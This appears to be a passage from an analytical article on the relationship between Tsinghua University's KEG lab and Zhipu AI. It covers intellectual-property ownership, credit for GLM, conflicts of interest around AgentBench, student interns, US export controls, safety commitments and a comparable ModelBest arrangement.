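Under a rule from China's Supreme People's Court, if a former employer assigned the work and a new employer provided the resources, the two employers' agreement determines who owns the result. If they can't agree, they share the rights according to their contributions. A court would probably treat two simultaneous employers similarly, so the agreement between Tsinghua and Zhipu is likely to matter more than the general rule.

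Zhipu described its own contracts in its prospectus:

| Who does the work | What Zhipu's contracts provide | Where Tsinghua could have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Zhipu owns "any and all inventions" they make while employed, as far as the law allows | If they also work or study at Tsinghua |
| Student interns | Zhipu owns what they develop in connection with their work there, even after they leave | If the work is also part of a university project |
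| "Certain consultants and advisors" | Zhipu owns what they develop in connection with their work for it | If they are Tsinghua professors |
| University partners | Zhipu is usually the sole owner, with a few exceptions | If the contract gives the university a share |

The word "certain" leaves open whether professors such as Tang, Li and Xu Bin have signed these terms. Even if they have, they can't sign away rights that already belong to Tsinghua. Zhipu also warned investors that if employees or partners use other people's intellectual property in their work for the company, "disputes may arise" over the results. It reported no material infringement disputes between 2022 and December 2025.

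In a typical joint project, Zhipu supplies the money, materials and data, and the university provides a lead professor and researchers. Zhipu owns the results and any commercial income, while the academics gain recognition. It shares ownership only in a few cases, mainly when the purpose is to support the university's own research. In December 2025 it had 86 registered patents in China and shared only four of them with universities or research institutes.

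Zhipu also said it had no arrangements to license intellectual property to or from third parties over the same period, so it was apparently not using Tsinghua patents under license. It must either own the technology it needs or rely on methods that anyone is free to use. The second explanation is plausible for the original GLM method, because the researchers published both the method and the code.

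Zhipu was founded in 2019, but at least one of its key patents was filed in 2015. The patent covers a way to extract important frames from surveillance video. It could have come from Zhipu's Nanjing subsidiary, which dates from 2013, or from Tsinghua or another earlier owner.

A prospectus for the planned Shanghai listing could clear up some of this, because companies applying to the STAR Market must disclose where their core technology came from, and examiners often ask professors' start-ups about university inventions and outside jobs. The spending plan that Caixin Global (2026) reported in June allocates 12 billion yuan to AI models, 2 billion to Zhipu's platform for selling access to them, and 1 billion to working capital, but does not address the technology's origins or professors' outside jobs.

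### Who gets credit for GLM

In the draft summary of its prospectus, Zhipu AI told investors that in 2021 "we launched GLM framework". In the section on its business, the company credits KEG with leading that work, but an investor who read only the summary would not learn that academics had published the method.

In another passage, Zhipu wrongly wrote that it had "co-established" KEG with Tsinghua's computer science department. KEG launched AMiner 13 years before Zhipu existed. The drafters may have confused KEG with newer institutions. Zhipu did set up the Beijing Key Laboratory of Foundation Models with Tsinghua and Peking University, and it is a founding partner of Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center.

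Zhipu also included its academic advisers' work when it described its research record, counting about 500 influential papers and more than 58,000 citations for the advisers and its research team together. That total is a poor measure of the company's own research, because the advisers include professors with long careers at Tsinghua.

### When the test comes from the same group

In its draft summary, Zhipu cites AgentBench as evidence of the quality of AutoGLM, its agent for operating phones and computers. AgentBench tests whether language models can complete tasks over several steps. Zhipu points out that Stanford's AI Index has recognized the test, but does not mention its own connection to the people who made the test.

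AgentBench (2023) lists Tang and Dong from KEG among its authors, along with Liu Xiao, Zeng Aohan and Du Zhengxiao, who had all worked on GLM-130B. Huang Minlie, whom Zhipu lists among its academic partners, is also an author. The paper's listed affiliations are Tsinghua, Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley. A reader would not learn from those affiliations or from Zhipu's summary that Tang had co-founded the company whose product later did well on the test.

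There is some evidence against deliberate favoritism. In the original AgentBench results, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first and an early open ChatGLM model ranked near the bottom. The researchers also made the test public so others can run it. Designing a test still gives a subtler advantage, because the designers know which skills it rewards and may train their models on similar tasks without intending to cheat.

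It is unclear which test produced the AutoGLM results. Zhipu reported that AutoGLM beat earlier leaders by more than 20% on phone tasks under AgentBench. The original AgentBench had eight types of task, including databases, web shopping and a card game, but none involved operating a phone. The result must therefore come from a later extension or a related test. Zhipu also evaluated AutoGLM on AndroidLab, another test that KEG researchers helped create.

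These ties weaken the evidence for AutoGLM more than the evidence for Zhipu's main models. For GLM-4.5, the company reported an average score of 63.2 on twelve tests, while rival models scored between 46.3 and 65.0. Some of those tests came from outside the Tsinghua group, including SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software problems. A note disclosing the overlap would have let investors judge the AgentBench result for themselves.

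### Students between a degree and a product

GLM-130B, led by students who were also Zhipu interns, is a clear example of student research becoming part of a commercial model. It is unclear whether any of that work counted toward their degrees.

Under Ministry of Education rules from 1999, a university owns what students invent while working on a supervisor's university project, unless the parties agree otherwise. Zhipu's internship contracts give the company what interns develop in their work for it. A student who works on a university project while interning at Zhipu could therefore create something that both institutions claim, just as a professor could.

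Students have less power to protect themselves. Zhipu's internship agreements include confidentiality and non-compete terms. A doctoral student may need to publish a result that the company wants to keep secret, or may want to join a competitor after graduating. A supervisor who also directs research at Zhipu can influence the student's degree, internship and job prospects.

Some students benefit. They work with far more computing power than most university labs have, and the interns who hold interests in Zhideng may have become wealthy. Du completed his undergraduate degree and doctorate at Tsinghua, and Zhipu now lists him among its leading technical staff. Tsinghua could reduce the risks by appointing a second supervisor with no financial interest in Zhipu and settling publication rights before an internship starts. It is unclear whether the university already does this.

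### How US export controls divide the partners

On January 16, 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to provide the listed companies with any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, including some products made outside the United States. The department said the companies had helped modernize China's military through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

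Tsinghua University was not part of that decision and had no entry of its own on the list in 2025. Under Commerce Department guidance, a listing does not automatically extend to a separate legal entity, so Zhipu's does not automatically cover Tsinghua, even though they share researchers. The department added BAAI, their partner on the early models, to the list in March 2025.

Shared equipment is harder to keep separate. Tsinghua can buy an ordinary US-made server for its own research without the license that Zhipu would need. But the restrictions apply if it buys the server for Zhipu or hands it over later. A supplier can also break the rules if it should have realized Zhipu was the real user, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is very likely. Tsinghua has little advantage in buying the most powerful AI chips, because the United States has restricted their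 sale to all buyers in China since 2022.

The listing limits joint papers much less. US export controls generally do not apply to published research, so KEG and Zhipu can keep writing papers together, and American academics can read and cite them. Zhipu can also rent computing power from other companies, although it warned investors that the US government might restrict cloud services too. In practice, Tsinghua and Zhipu need clear records of who owns and uses each machine, even when the same people work for both.

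### Who answers for safety

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the only company from mainland China among the first 16 signatories. The signatories promised to assess and manage serious risks from their most advanced models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open about their methods. The commitments are voluntary, and Tsinghua did not sign them. They apply to GLM models that Zhipu develops or releases, even if professors helped build them, but not to models that KEG releases on its own.

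Chinese regulations also place most of the responsibility on Zhipu. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public, as Zhipu does with its chatbot, is responsible for the service's content and, in many cases, must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules don't cover universities that only do research and offer no public service.

Responsibility is less clear once a model's weights are public. Another company can download a GLM model, change it and offer its own service, which makes that company the provider under Chinese rules. Neither Zhipu nor Tsinghua can recall the copies, so the best time for safety testing is before release. Zhipu now publishes the main GLM models through its own account, so it is the natural choice to do that testing and report the results.

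Zhipu's record on its promises is mixed. Zhipu and the other Seoul signatories agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but Zhipu had not done so when the summit opened. In its prospectus, the company cited its inclusion in the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index as a sign of recognition. It left out its grade, a D, although only three of the six companies did better.

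### The case for close ties

The strongest argument for the partnership is computing power. Zhipu's spending on computing services rose more than a hundredfold, from RMB14.6 million in 2022 to RMB1.55 billion in 2024, which no ordinary university group could pay. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Without a partner like Zhipu, KEG's researchers would probably have had to study large models built by others.

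That access gives the company influence over academic research, because it can decide which experiments get its chips. Zhipu says its university projects tend to be more fundamental and academic than its own research, which would leave professors some independence. But it also says these projects mainly explore uses of large models in specific fields, and that it does model training in-house. If so, academics may have less access to model training than the long author lists suggest.

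Researchers elsewhere also benefit, because they can study Zhipu's open models without paying to train them. By June 2025, the company had released more than 50 such models, which users had downloaded over 45 million times. It has no obligation to keep releasing them, and it has kept some important models private, including the main version of GLM-4. Tsinghua gains financially through its stake, but most of that gain depends on the share price, which could fall before Huakong sells.

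### The case against

No one appears to have published a detailed criticism of the relationship between KEG and Zhipu. Objections to such ties come from general debates about corporate influence on universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding can shape which questions researchers ask, even if no one interferes with the answers.

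This concern is unusually direct in Tang's case because he owns a large stake in the company and can guide research at both institutions. His financial interest could lead KEG toward coding agents and away from less profitable subjects. A defender could reply that Tang's expertise is what makes him useful to both, and there is no clear evidence that Zhipu has distorted KEG's research.

There is better evidence that public resources have helped private shareholders. State research grants supported the early GLM papers, Tsinghua trained many of the people who wrote them, and Zhipu receives government grants. Private investors and the founders now own most of the company. The Chinese government responds that this is the purpose of technology transfer, in which companies turn research into products and the university keeps a share. Without the 2019 appraisal, no one can judge whether Tsinghua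 got a fair price.

Disclosure would address much of this criticism without ending the partnership. Tsinghua could publish the terms of the original transfer and its rules for professors with a stake in Zhipu. Researchers could state their shareholdings in joint papers, including those that present tests Zhipu later uses to promote its products.

### A similar arrangement at ModelBest

Another company, ModelBest, has a similar relationship with Tsinghua's computer science department. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor in the department's natural language processing group, co-founded it in 2022. ModelBest develops MiniCPM, a family of small models that can run on phones, and researchers from both the company and the university write papers about them. They release the models through the account of OpenBMB, an open-source community that ModelBest and the Tsinghua group jointly support, so the account's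 name does not suggest a single owner.

A dispute in 2024 showed how university material can end up in a company's model. A team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, which turned out to be closely based on one of ModelBest's MiniCPM models. Part of the evidence was that both models could read ancient characters on bamboo slips in Tsinghua's collection and made the same mistakes. ModelBest's team had trained its model on scans of the slips that it had labeled itself and never published, so Llama3-V had inherited the ability from ModelBest's model.
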